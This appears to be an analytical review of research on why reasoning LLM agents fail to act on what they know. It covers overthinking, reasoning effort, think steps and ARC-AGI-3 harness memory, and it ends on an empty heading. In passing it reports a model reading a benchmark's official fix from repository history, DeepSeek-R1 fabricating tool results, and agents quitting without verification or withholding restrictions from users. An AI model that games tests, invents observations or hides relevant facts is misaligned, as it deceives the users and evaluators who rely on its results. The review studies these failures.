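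When a problem lacked a fact needed to solve it, DeepSeek-R1 expressed doubt that it was solvable in 95.5% of its responses, on average around the second step of its reasoning. But it declined to answer or asked for the missing fact in only 16.5%. S1.1-32B, another reasoning model, expressed doubt every time and declined or asked in 16%. Both models kept rereading the question and guessing what the user had meant. DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 3,246 tokens on these problems, compared with 1,226 on complete versions of them.

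GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, did better with about 200 tokens, declining or asking 47% of the time. But o1, a reasoning model, did best at 56%, so training a model to reason evidently does not have to make it worse at this. All of these models have since been replaced.

However, a model can doubt that a question is complete without knowing that it is incomplete. Fan, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o check each reasoning step for signs of doubt, but reported the results only for incomplete questions. If the models often express similar doubts about complete questions, they may have good reason to carry on. Answering on a stated assumption can also be sensible when a school problem seems to contain a misprint, though it would be a poor way to diagnose a pump.

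Some newer agents often fail to notice a problem in the first place. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) gave four models short planning problems and told them that some might be impossible. The models rarely recognised the impossible ones, and they often acted without inspecting the current state first. They could have reduced their ignorance by looking, so they need a different remedy from a model that notices a problem and continues anyway.

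### Does the written reasoning cause the action?

A model may reason correctly and then act differently because its written reasoning does not control its action. The action might come from internal computation that never appears in the text, even as the model writes a plausible argument. Researchers can test this by changing the written reasoning, keeping the situation the same, and checking whether the action changes.

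Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, swapped a model's reasoning in a small file system where it had to archive unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. They made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and had Qwen3-8B write its reasoning for each. With the reasoning written for the locked version, the model never moved the locked file. With the reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs. It moved the file in almost as many pairs (45) when the file really was unlocked, so the action followed the reasoning even when the history contradicted it.

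They also replaced the reasoning with other text in 400 saved situations. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file were aimed at a locked one.

| Text before the action | Attempts aimed at a locked file (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 49 |
| A row of dots as long as the reasoning | 47 |
| A correct table of every file's lock and location | 32 |
| The model's own reasoning | 6 |

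With the correct table, the model often moved files that the table listed as locked, which is another knowing-doing gap. A chain of thought seems to help by connecting such facts to a choice. When Mouseli and Moayedi edited only the statements about locks in a finished chain of thought, the model's move changed in only one pair, so the conclusion and plan apparently influenced the move more than the facts listed before them.

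Swapping the reasoning had little effect in only one case, which was the newer Qwen3.5-9B on a harder version of the task. In that version, an event changed the file's lock after the start, and the model had to work out the lock's current state. The swap still redirected Qwen3-8B there.

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, a small open reasoning model from OpenAI, fetch a key and reach a goal on a grid. To track its decisions as they formed, they interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a move. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In the 753 decisions where the model also stated a choice in its reasoning, its preferred move almost always settled before that statement, typically 523 tokens earlier.

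The second half of the reasoning may still matter, because text can change the decision even at a late stage. Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct. When the model had given its eventual choice a probability below 70%, it always switched to the second choice. When that probability was at least 95%, it still switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in fewer than 10% of cases. Reasoning transplanted from a different position also strongly shifted the choice towards the move that went with that reasoning.

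In both experiments, written reasoning clearly influenced what the model did. But most of the decisions tested were ordinary cases in which reasoning and action agree, so the experiments do not show whether reasoning had any influence in the cases that make up the knowing-doing gap. Okcu and colleagues describe three such cases, in which gpt-oss-20b walked into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly answered that the way was blocked.

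### Habits and rewards

Another explanation is that familiar or frequent patterns override the reasoning. Gemma2 2B's copying fits this, and larger models also have habits that the evidence does not justify. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) gave Gemini 2.5, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek two options, X and Y, that paid out equally often. The models almost always tried X first, and an early payout often led them to stay with it. An option's name can also bias a model's choices, as misleading names did for Qwen3-32B in *Semantic Bandits*, although that experiment limited the model's reasoning to 150 tokens.

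Gemma2 27B mostly avoided copying frequent actions but still had a large knowing-doing gap, so copying cannot fully explain the gap. A preference for options that have already produced rewards would fit the model's behaviour better.

A third explanation is that training on complete questions rewarded correct answers but not good decisions about when to answer. Fan, Li and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, and they also blame the lack of effective limits on response length. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to unsolvable formulas. Afterwards it wrote longer responses to arithmetic problems and declined incomplete ones less often. This shows that a model can learn the behaviour by imitation, but it doesn't show that rewards created it in DeepSeek-R1.

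In some cases, an agent that acts badly may still be doing what its reasoning recommends. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) treats step-by-step reasoning as a greedy procedure that picks whatever looks best at each step, so an agent can follow its reasoning perfectly and still plan badly.

More targeted experiments could separate these explanations. Researchers could take the rounds in which a model calculated correctly but chose wrongly, and add a sentence to the reasoning that states the correct decision. If the model then chose correctly, the original reasoning had probably failed to reach a clear conclusion. If it still chose wrongly, something other than the text was controlling the action.

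To test for habit, researchers could keep the reasoning fixed and change only the options' names, their order or how often each appears in the history. Any change in the model's action would then come from those features. To test the training explanation, they would need to train two copies of the same model on the same mixture of complete and incomplete questions, rewarding one only for correct answers and the other also for asking or declining to answer when a fact is missing. If both copies noticed the missing facts equally often but only the second acted on them, the rewards would be the likely cause.

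## Reasoning in place of acting

An agent that has narrowed a pump's fault to the cable or the motor might keep reasoning about what a reading at the motor's terminals would show, without ever taking the reading. *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of behaviour overthinking, where an agent relies on internal reasoning instead of seeking or using feedback from its environment.

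Researchers also use "overthinking" for a milder problem, such as a model writing hundreds of tokens to add 2 and 3. The model already has every fact it needs, so it mainly wastes computation. An agent that reasons when it should be gathering information can get the answer wrong, because it still lacks a fact it needs. This second kind of overthinking doesn't depend on how much the agent writes. An agent overthinks in this sense if it writes "this fixes it" and quits without running the test, but not if it writes 5,000 tokens to choose a measurement and then takes it.

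### Scoring 3,908 software repairs

Cuadron and colleagues studied overthinking on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects. The agent has to find the cause in the code and edit the files so that the project's tests pass. The models included o1, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which are reasoning models, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not. All of them are now old. They used the same harness and produced 3,908 trajectories, which are full logs of an agent's actions and their results. (The abstract gives the number as 4,018.)

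The logs showed three patterns. In "analysis paralysis", the agent keeps extending its plan instead of fixing the error in front of it. In "rogue actions", it issues several actions that depend on one another in a single turn, usually after a setback, as if each were certain to work. In "premature disengagement", it ends the task without checking, either because it expects its fix to work or because it has concluded it can't solve the problem.

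Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read every log and scored it from 0 to 10. A score of 3 or less meant that the agent always interacted with its environment, and a score of 8 or more meant that it relied entirely on its own reasoning. The model's instructions described the three patterns without using the word "overthinking", and did not state whether the repair had worked. To check the scores, four experts scored 20 randomly chosen logs by hand, and their scores correlated strongly with the model's.

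Reasoning models had an average score of 3.5, and the others 2.2. The text calls this "nearly three times higher", but 3.5 is about 1.6 times 2.2. Models with higher scores repaired fewer bugs. Each additional point in the score was associated with a success rate 7.9 percentage points lower among reasoning models and 15.9 percentage points lower among the others.

The overthinking score also helped to choose between attempts. At low reasoning effort, o1 repaired 21.0% of the bugs for $400, and at high effort it repaired 29.1% for $1,400. When Cuadron and colleagues ran it twice at low effort and kept the attempt with the lower score, it repaired 27.3% for $800. With three attempts, it repaired 30.3% for $1,200. These figures exclude the cost of running the judge.

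### Does overthinking cause the failures?

Hard bugs or weak models could cause both long planning and failure. The correlation between overthinking and failure compares whole models, and the published statistics for the non-reasoning group imply a sample of only six. Smaller models had higher overthinking scores, but a 7-billion-parameter model fails at software repair for many reasons besides overthinking.

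Some of the correlation also comes from the scoring rules. An agent that gives up without a fix gets a 10, and it can't have repaired the bug. An agent that applies the same failed fix again and again gets a 0, because it waits for a result each time. The rules include the line "Stuck in a loop is good." A low score therefore doesn't mean that the agent learned anything from the feedback. The judge did not see the final result, but a language model can often guess it from the error messages and failed tests in the logs.

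Comparisons between similar models give less support to the claim that reasoning models overthink more. DeepSeek-R1 scored about the same for overthinking as DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek built it from. QwQ-32B scored 2.28, and Qwen2.5-32B, a non-reasoning model of the same size from the same developer, scored 2.31. The difference did appear in smaller models that had learned to reason by imitating R1.

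Contrary to what the theory suggests, o1 had a lower overthinking score at high reasoning effort (2.43) than at low effort (2.77), and it repaired more bugs at high effort. Cuadron and colleagues take this as a sign that more reasoning tokens can reduce overthinking. The result also shows that their score measures something other than the amount of reasoning.

The overthinking score may partly reflect trouble with the harness. A model that has trouble writing actions in a text format might well put several in one turn. When o1 at high effort could request actions through its built-in tool-calling format instead of writing them as text, its overthinking score fell from 2.43 to 1.05 and its success rate rose from 29.1% to 47.7%. On a separate test of tool use, though, the built-in format raised o1's score only from 36% to 41%, so Cuadron and colleagues doubt that the format explains the whole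 improvement.

The gain from choosing between attempts is better evidence, since both attempts face the same bug. Choosing by overthinking score beat the success rate of about 21% expected from a random choice, so the score helps predict which attempt worked. But overthinking may be a symptom of an attempt that went wrong early and led to endless planning or giving up. Choosing also doesn't improve any attempt. If two independent attempts each succeed 21% of the time, at least one succeeds 38% of the time, and a good enough selector could approach that figure. To show that overthinking causes failure, an experiment has to change how much a model reasons and measure the effect on its actions.

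### Changing only the reasoning effort

In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran much newer models at several effort levels, keeping the tasks, prompts and harness the same. One test was Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. Each agent attempted each task once per level, so every figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

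| Model | No reasoning | Low | Medium | High | Highest tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39 | 49 | 53 | 63 | 71 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66 | 76 | 76 | 85 | 82 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 57 | 64 | 71 | 75 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65 | 56 | – | 64 | 70 |
| Kimi K3 | – | 78 | – | 81 | 73 |
| Inkling | 43 | 32 | 29 | 36 | 37 |

When reasoning is on, more of it usually helps. Turning it off hurts less than one might expect, and Claude Sonnet 5 did as well without reasoning as at its highest reasoning level.

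One possible reason is that agents act more when they don't reason. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every reasoning level, the agent averaged 21.5 calls to the model with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort. Here a little reasoning took the place of acting, and the runs without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much as those at low effort.

From low effort upward, more reasoning tends to lead agents to act more. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of larger software repairs, GPT-5.6 Sol made 14.7 calls per solved task at low effort and 28.4 at the highest level. Agents also spent more of their effort checking their own work. Some of the extra activity was not useful. The original test environment included the project's later history, which contained the official fix, and GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix in 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at the highest. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted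 internet access, it solved 59% of tasks at both levels. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash still gained 16 and 18 percentage points from low to highest effort, though these gains were measured on only 44 tasks.

At least one current model looks for less information when it reasons more. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) tested six models at default and high effort on 240 tasks in which an agent works in a team. In 30 of these, the team needs something that nobody has asked the agent to do. For example, a supplier announces that prices will rise on Monday, and a colleague on leave has an £18,640 order planned for that day. The agent can place the order early, but it has to open the team's shared queue to discover the order.

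| Model | Initiative tasks passed, default effort (%) | High effort (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 87 | 97 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 80 | 98 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 73 | 98 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 55 | 61 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 52 | 27 |

At high effort, Kimi K3.1 Pro wrote 26% more on these tasks but made 54 tool calls per run instead of 89. It read less of the shared workspace, and in its failed runs it never mentioned the problem. This closely fits the definition of overthinking. The tasks and the model stayed the same, so the change can't be explained by harder tasks or a weaker model. But the five other models improved on the same tasks, so the effect depends on how each model uses its extra reasoning.

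### A compulsory thinking step with users

Many agents get missing facts from a person who also depends on them for information. In *Thinking Makes LLM Agents Introverted*, Li, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested whether thinking before every step helps in this situation. They used seven models and three sets of tasks with simulated users: 115 requests to an online shop, 50 to an airline and 224 to a phone assistant. In the main experiment, the agent either worked normally or had to call a "think" function before every reply and every other tool call. The user could not see these thoughts.

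This is closer to a proper experiment than a comparison of different models is, because the same model does the same tasks with and without the step. But it doesn't compare reasoning with no reasoning, because some of the models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, already reason without the step.

| Model | Shop, normal (%) | Shop, must think (%) | Airline, normal (%) | Airline, must think (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
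| GPT-5 | 75 | 73 | 50 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69 | 68 | 58 | 52 |
| GPT-4o | 64 | 58 | 44 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68 | 37 | 58 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 73 | 66 | 54 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60 | 54 | 34 | 18 |

On the phone tasks, where the score measures how closely the agent's actions match a set of required ones, all six models did worse with the compulsory step. Four lost less than one point, GPT-5 lost six and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 19. Across the three sets of tasks, the agent did better without the step in 17 of the 18 comparisons. Most of the individual drops are too small to be meaningful, since one airline task is worth two points, but so many in the same direction are hard to attribute to chance.

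Li, Oh and colleagues traced the losses to what the agents told their users. When they had to think first, most models wrote shorter replies. DeepSeek-V3.1 went from 1.24 long replies per task to 0.40. GPT-4.1 split the replies into single statements and labeled each as giving the user information or asking for something. Nearly every model gave less information under this requirement. A person who repeated the count on 20 of DeepSeek-V3.1's conversations found a smaller drop, from 47 informative statements per conversation to 38, compared with GPT-4.1's count of 48 to 33.

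In one shop task, the agent with the thinking step failed because it didn't tell the customer about a restriction. She wanted to cancel a garden hose she had just ordered, but the shop could only cancel whole orders, and she would rather keep the hose than lose the other items. The agent without the step told her that cancelling would remove everything, so she dropped the request. The agent with the step listed the order and asked her to confirm the cancellation without mentioning the restriction, and she confirmed. In an airline task, the agent with the step offered a customer new nonstop return flights without saying that his existing return flight was already nonstop, so he changed it needlessly. Li, Oh and colleagues picked such cases because the thinking agent had failed and the other had succeeded, so the cases don't show how common the problem is.

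Shorter replies can't explain the largest losses. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about half of its successes across the shop and airline tasks, even though it wrote about as many long replies as before. It neither gained nor lost successes when the agent wrote its thoughts as a ReAct-style prefix instead of calling a function. This suggests the function itself caused much of the loss, perhaps by disrupting the model's other tool calls.

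The results from the prefix version also weaken the general claim. In its 14 comparisons on the shop and airline tasks, thinking did better in seven, acting directly did better in five, and two were ties. With thinking, the score of Qwen3-30B, which was tested only in this version, fell from 54% to 23% on the shop task but rose from 34% to 40% on the airline task. There is good evidence that a compulsory thinking function harms agents of this kind, but much weaker evidence that thinking harms them in general.

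As a remedy, Li, Oh and colleagues added an instruction to interact actively with the user and disclose as much information as possible. On the shop tasks, it raised the success rate by 2.9 points for GPT-4o, 2.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.7 for DeepSeek-V3.1. On the airline tasks, the gains were 2, 0 and 4 points, respectively. They tried the instruction only on agents without the thinking step, so it may help agents in general, but nobody has shown that it undoes the damage from forcing agents to think. A direct test would add the instruction to agents that had to think and see whether they improved more than agents without the thinking step.

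### Where early reasoning models did better

*Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (Zhou, Tie and colleagues, 2025) compared three ordinary models with five reasoning models on nine kinds of task, in a test called LaRMA. The models ran in a ReAct loop and normally saw a few worked examples first. Most of the task types had only 55 cases, so one case changes the score by almost two points. The table shows five of the eight models, the first two of which are ordinary.

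| Accuracy (%) | Writing a plan | Using a tool correctly | Online shop | Household game | Household game, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20 | 89 | 82 | 89 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 83 | 71 | 95 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 16 | 78 | 84 | 64 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 91 | 86 | 76 | 89 | 71 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 19 | 27 | 15 | 5 | – |

The two best reasoning models were far ahead at writing plans. Planning problems are static and give the starting situation, the permitted actions and the goal, so they suit a long chain of thought. The same models had no clear advantage in the online shop and the household game, where the agent has to look for things.

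The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better than GPT-4o in the household game when they had no worked examples to copy. Without the examples, GPT-4o's score fell from 89% to 5%, while the two reasoning models each lost about 20 points. This is evidence that reasoning helps an agent in an unfamiliar environment, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, still scored 60%.

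DeepSeek-R1 scored 16% on tool use partly because of overthinking. Zhou and colleagues found that it tended to make up data when it had no real result from a tool. More generally, they saw reasoning models write out a series of future actions with imagined observations, then continue as if those observations were real. Training a model to reason does not necessarily cause this, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well on the same tool tasks.

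Zhou and colleagues also removed the written thoughts from the ReAct loop for four models. In the household game, three of the four did worse without them, by 4 to 11 points. In the online shop, three of the four did better, by 7 to 16 points. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the household game requires more planning and a better record of where things are, while quick, direct steps work better for shopping. In 2022, ReAct's thoughts had helped PaLM-540B in both environments.

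### When more reasoning helps, does nothing or harms

More reasoning helps most when the agent can observe what it needs but has to work out what the observations mean or where to look next. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) tests agents on series of five tasks, and in its harder condition the tools change during a series. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 10% of these series at low reasoning effort and 90% at high effort. Extra reasoning reduced its failed searches, but this does not show that it found the most efficient way to recover.

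Reasoning does not help when the agent already succeeds. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), Claude Opus 5 got full marks on two software projects at all five effort levels, and on one of them the highest level cost 2.3 times as much as the lowest. Reasoning also can't supply a fact that only an action would reveal. Older models often gained nothing from it. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which tested models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o4-mini, higher effort failed to improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

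More reasoning does harm when it delays or replaces an action the agent needs to take. *Lies We Can See* (2026) put GPT-5 mini in a social game as an impostor who has to eliminate the other players before they finish their missions. At high effort, the model kept waiting for a moment with no witnesses, which gave the others time to finish, and its win rate fell from 58% to 21%. This was an exploratory test of one model over 24 matches. Kimi K3.1 Pro's unread workspace and the unmentioned cancellation rule are similar failures, in which the agent doesn't take an easy and useful action that is available.

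It is hard to tell in advance which of these conditions applies. When Sun and colleagues let models choose their own effort level from the task description, the models did not consistently do better than a random choice. A simpler policy worked well. The model started at the lowest reasoning level and retried at the highest only if an outside check showed that the first attempt had failed. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 89% with this policy, compared with 83% when it always used the highest level, and cost 17% less to run. Some of that gain comes from having a second attempt. On another set of software tasks, two attempts at high effort solved slightly more than one at low and one at high, but cost about 60% more. The policy also needs a reliable check, which an agent with incomplete information may still have to find.

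## Keeping earlier reasoning between actions: the ARC-AGI-3 results

Changing what the harness carried over from one action to the next raised one model's score from 17.5% to 98% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games with no stated rules or goal. Sun and colleagues had instead kept the harness the same and varied reasoning effort.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games. On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and takes one action: pressing one of up to five keys, undoing the last move or clicking a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and their designers tried to avoid any likeness to existing games. The player has to find out what each key does, which shapes matter and what counts as winning. The first level of each game is easy, and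 later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

The score counts actions and ignores thinking. For each level, the human baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the people who finished it on their first encounter with the game. If the baseline for level $l$ is $h_l$ actions and the agent takes $a_l$, the level earns

$$S_l = \left[\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)\right]^2$$

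Because of the square, an agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns a quarter of the marks, and one that takes three times as many earns a ninth. Level $l$ also has weight $l$, so later levels count for more. An agent that completes $k$ of a game's $n$ levels scores

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

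The first term stops very quick play on early levels from making up for levels the agent never finished.

Suppose an agent finishes three of a game's five levels, taking 40 actions on each when the human baseline is 20. Each of those levels scores 0.25. Together they account for 6 of the 15 units of weight, so the score for the game is 6/15 × 0.25, or 10%. If the agent had taken 20 actions on each, the score would have been 40%.

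ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, which anyone can play and study. Another 55 are semi-private, and ARC Prize uses them to test models through their developers' interfaces. The last 55 are fully private and are used for a competition. The public games are deliberately easier, so public and semi-private scores are not comparable, even for the same model.

At the launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best semi-private score, 0.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4% and GPT-5.4 scored 0.2%. An agent that clears only the first of a game's five levels, at the human pace, earns 6.7% for that game. It would score 0.5% overall if it did this in about four of the 55 games and earned nothing in the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had succeeded every time on the grid maps of Park and colleagues, so they could explore an unknown space. In ARC-AGI-3 they also had to discover what their actions did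 and what the goal was.

ARC Prize states that people can solve all of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. A typical person doesn't finish every game.

### Three ways to misread a game

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* looked for the causes of these low scores in 160 replays from two spring 2026 models. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% on the semi-private games and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18%. ARC Prize wrote down a winning strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

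The most common failure was to notice what an action did without working out what it was for. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket to the right angle and then dip it in paint to copy a pattern. By its fourth action, Opus 4.7 had identified the key that turned the bucket, and by its sixth, it had observed another key apply the paint. It never worked out that it had to turn the bucket before dipping it, and it scored zero.

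The models also mistook the games for ones they knew, including Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 misidentified a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle. It then used its actions to test ideas that would make sense only in Breakout.

Sometimes a model completed a level with a wrong theory of how the game worked. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough that this error didn't matter. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus 4.7 kept clicking on the targets to "fill" them and never recovered.

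According to ARC Prize, Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory early and act on it confidently, even when the theory was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas and was more likely to mention the right one, but it often didn't commit to any. In a game of mirrored movement, it described the mirror effect and then went back to considering whether the game was Tetris, Frogger, Pong or the Tower of Hanoi. This is a kind of knowing-doing gap, though GPT-5.5's confidence in the idea may never have been high enough to count as knowledge.

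Such accounts are weaker evidence than scores. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the ordinary tests, so ARC Prize ran it again in a special mode that prompted it to describe its thinking. The official score does not come from that mode. ARC Prize's descriptions of Opus 4.7 in the mirror game also conflict. According to the replay analysis, the model correctly interpreted the mirrored movement by its fourth action. A month later, ARC Prize published notes on Claude Opus 4.8, which szatkus1 (2026) shared in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. According to those notes, Opus 4.7 completed the same level by brute force in 136 actions and never stated the rule. The two accounts may describe different runs.

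Opus 4.8 found the mirror rule by the fifth frame and cleared the level in 24 actions. In a maze game it cleared three levels, then used about 490 actions on the fourth while going through five theories that contradicted one another. It scored 1.5% on the semi-private games.

### Reasoning deleted after every move

ARC Prize described all of this as a weakness of the models. OpenAI's staff suspected another cause, because GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game but scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports two problems with what the official harness retained.

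The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. Suppose the model presses a key to test whether two blocks mirror each other, and plans to press a second key if they do. On the next turn it sees the key it pressed and the new grid, but not the hypothesis or the plan. It has to work out from its own moves what it was testing, on that turn and every later one. GPT-5.6 Sol spent a long time on each action and made little progress. Much of its reasoning, which could be mistaken for overthinking, went into recovering what it had already worked out.

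The harness also dropped the oldest part of the history once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history could hold at most about 42 grids. A person needs about 50 actions to complete the sixth level of one of the public games. An agent that took as many actions would lose the start of the level from its history before reaching the end.

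Models could partly get around this by writing notes in their visible replies, which stayed in the history until they became too old. The original instructions mentioned this option in a single sentence. But ARC Prize noticed that GPT and Gemini models often replied with only the name of an action, so they passed almost nothing on to their next turn. In June 2026 it rewrote the instructions to invite notes explicitly. Retesting the six earlier models would have cost about $40,000, so ARC Prize left their scores unchanged. The very low results for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore come from models that may have kept almost no record of their thinking.

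OpenAI reran the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the chain of thought from earlier steps available at later ones, and compaction summarises old history instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. It finished all six levels of one game where no leading model had got past the first level under the official harness. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester would score 48% on these games.

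The fall in tokens supports OpenAI's explanation. If the model had done better by thinking harder about each move, it would probably have written more. It wrote much less, as one would expect if it had stopped working out the game afresh on every turn. Another, simpler reason the old harness would hurt this model in particular is that OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning left in the conversation, so deleting that reasoning put GPT-5.6 Sol in a situation unlike its training.

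OpenAI published one score with both settings turned on, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. It says that the model thought for less time and had more coherent strategies when it kept its earlier reasoning, and that compaction brought a further improvement, but it gives no separate figures. OpenAI also ran the test itself and had an interest in the result.

### Which scores count

Five days before OpenAI's post, Claude Opus 5 set a new record of 30.2% on the semi-private games, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared this figure with OpenAI's 38.3%, which was measured on different games.

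| Model and harness | Public games (%) | Semi-private games (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, official | 4.9 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, official | 13.3 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning retained and history compacted | 38.3 | – |
| Claude Opus 5, official | – | 30.2 |

Both models with two official scores did much better on the public games than on the semi-private ones. If retained reasoning and compaction had raised GPT-5.6 Sol's semi-private score by the same proportion as on the public games, it would have scored about 22%, below Opus 5. That is only a rough guess, since the proportion might not hold.

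Even the official scores may not be strictly comparable. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If it did, some of Opus 5's lead could have come from better memory.

ARC Prize originally opposed harnesses firmly. It argued that designers can put their own intelligence into a harness, and that a generally intelligent system should not need outside help to approach a new task. It had some evidence for this. Researchers built harnesses with three of the public games in mind, and ARC Prize then tested them on the other public games. One of these harnesses, from Duke University, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it.

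In his reply to OpenAI, Chollet still ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. But he accepted general settings that a developer offers to all its customers and did not create for ARC-AGI-3. Different developers would then use different settings, which he called "a potential parity issue", but he thought this acceptable if ARC Prize reported the settings and costs clearly.

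### GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses

ARC Prize has since published scores from two harnesses, which its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports scores for one model in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. All of these scores are for the semi-private games.

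| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Cost | Provider Adapter (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | $49,791 | 96.7 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5 | $38,166 | 98.0 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6 | $48,090 | 98.4 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8 | $40,705 | 99.9 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | $37,317 | 98.4 | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | $26,098 | 98.6 | $17,332 |

Raising reasoning effort from medium to maximum adds 24 points to the score in the Standard column but hardly changes it in the Provider Adapter column. Part of this difference is a ceiling effect, because a model that already scores 98% can't gain much. With 55 games, a single complete failure lowers the score by 1.8 points, so the range from 96.7% to 99.9% amounts to less than two games. But the comparison still shows that a result about reasoning effort can depend heavily on the harness. When the harness discards each turn's reasoning,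 the model has to repeat much of it, and some of the extra effort goes into that repetition.

Oddly, GPT-6 Astra scored twice as high in the Standard harness with reasoning switched off as it did at low effort. This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, the model would do that thinking privately and lose it. At higher effort, it might reason well enough on each turn to make up for the loss, or write better notes. ARC Prize could check this by measuring how much Astra wrote in its replies at each effort level.

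The row with no reasoning also complicates OpenAI's account of why memory helps, because the adapter raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7% at a setting where there should be little or no private reasoning to retain. Most of that gain probably came from keeping a fuller history of moves, grids and replies. Retained reasoning may matter more for other models or at other levels of effort, but the Astra results alone do not show that it is the main reason the adapter helps. ARC Prize would need two more runs to find out, one with retained reasoning but no compaction and the other with compaction but no retained reasoning.

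Better memory also saved money. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same effort, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took a little over a quarter of the time. Within each harness, the most expensive runs were often among the worst, presumably because an agent that doesn't understand a game keeps taking more turns.

At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The count includes every action spent finding out how a game works. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI even after models could finish the games. Instead, it found that leading models either fail to understand a game or understand it and play about as efficiently as people.

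Astra's notes in the Standard harness suggest how it kept track. It invented a compact notation for each game, recording the positions of objects, the controls that moved them and the steps still to come. One entry, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", means that on turn 5 the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. This skill is useful in the Standard harness because a model may lose any information it leaves out of its notes.

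### Whether the ability was there all along

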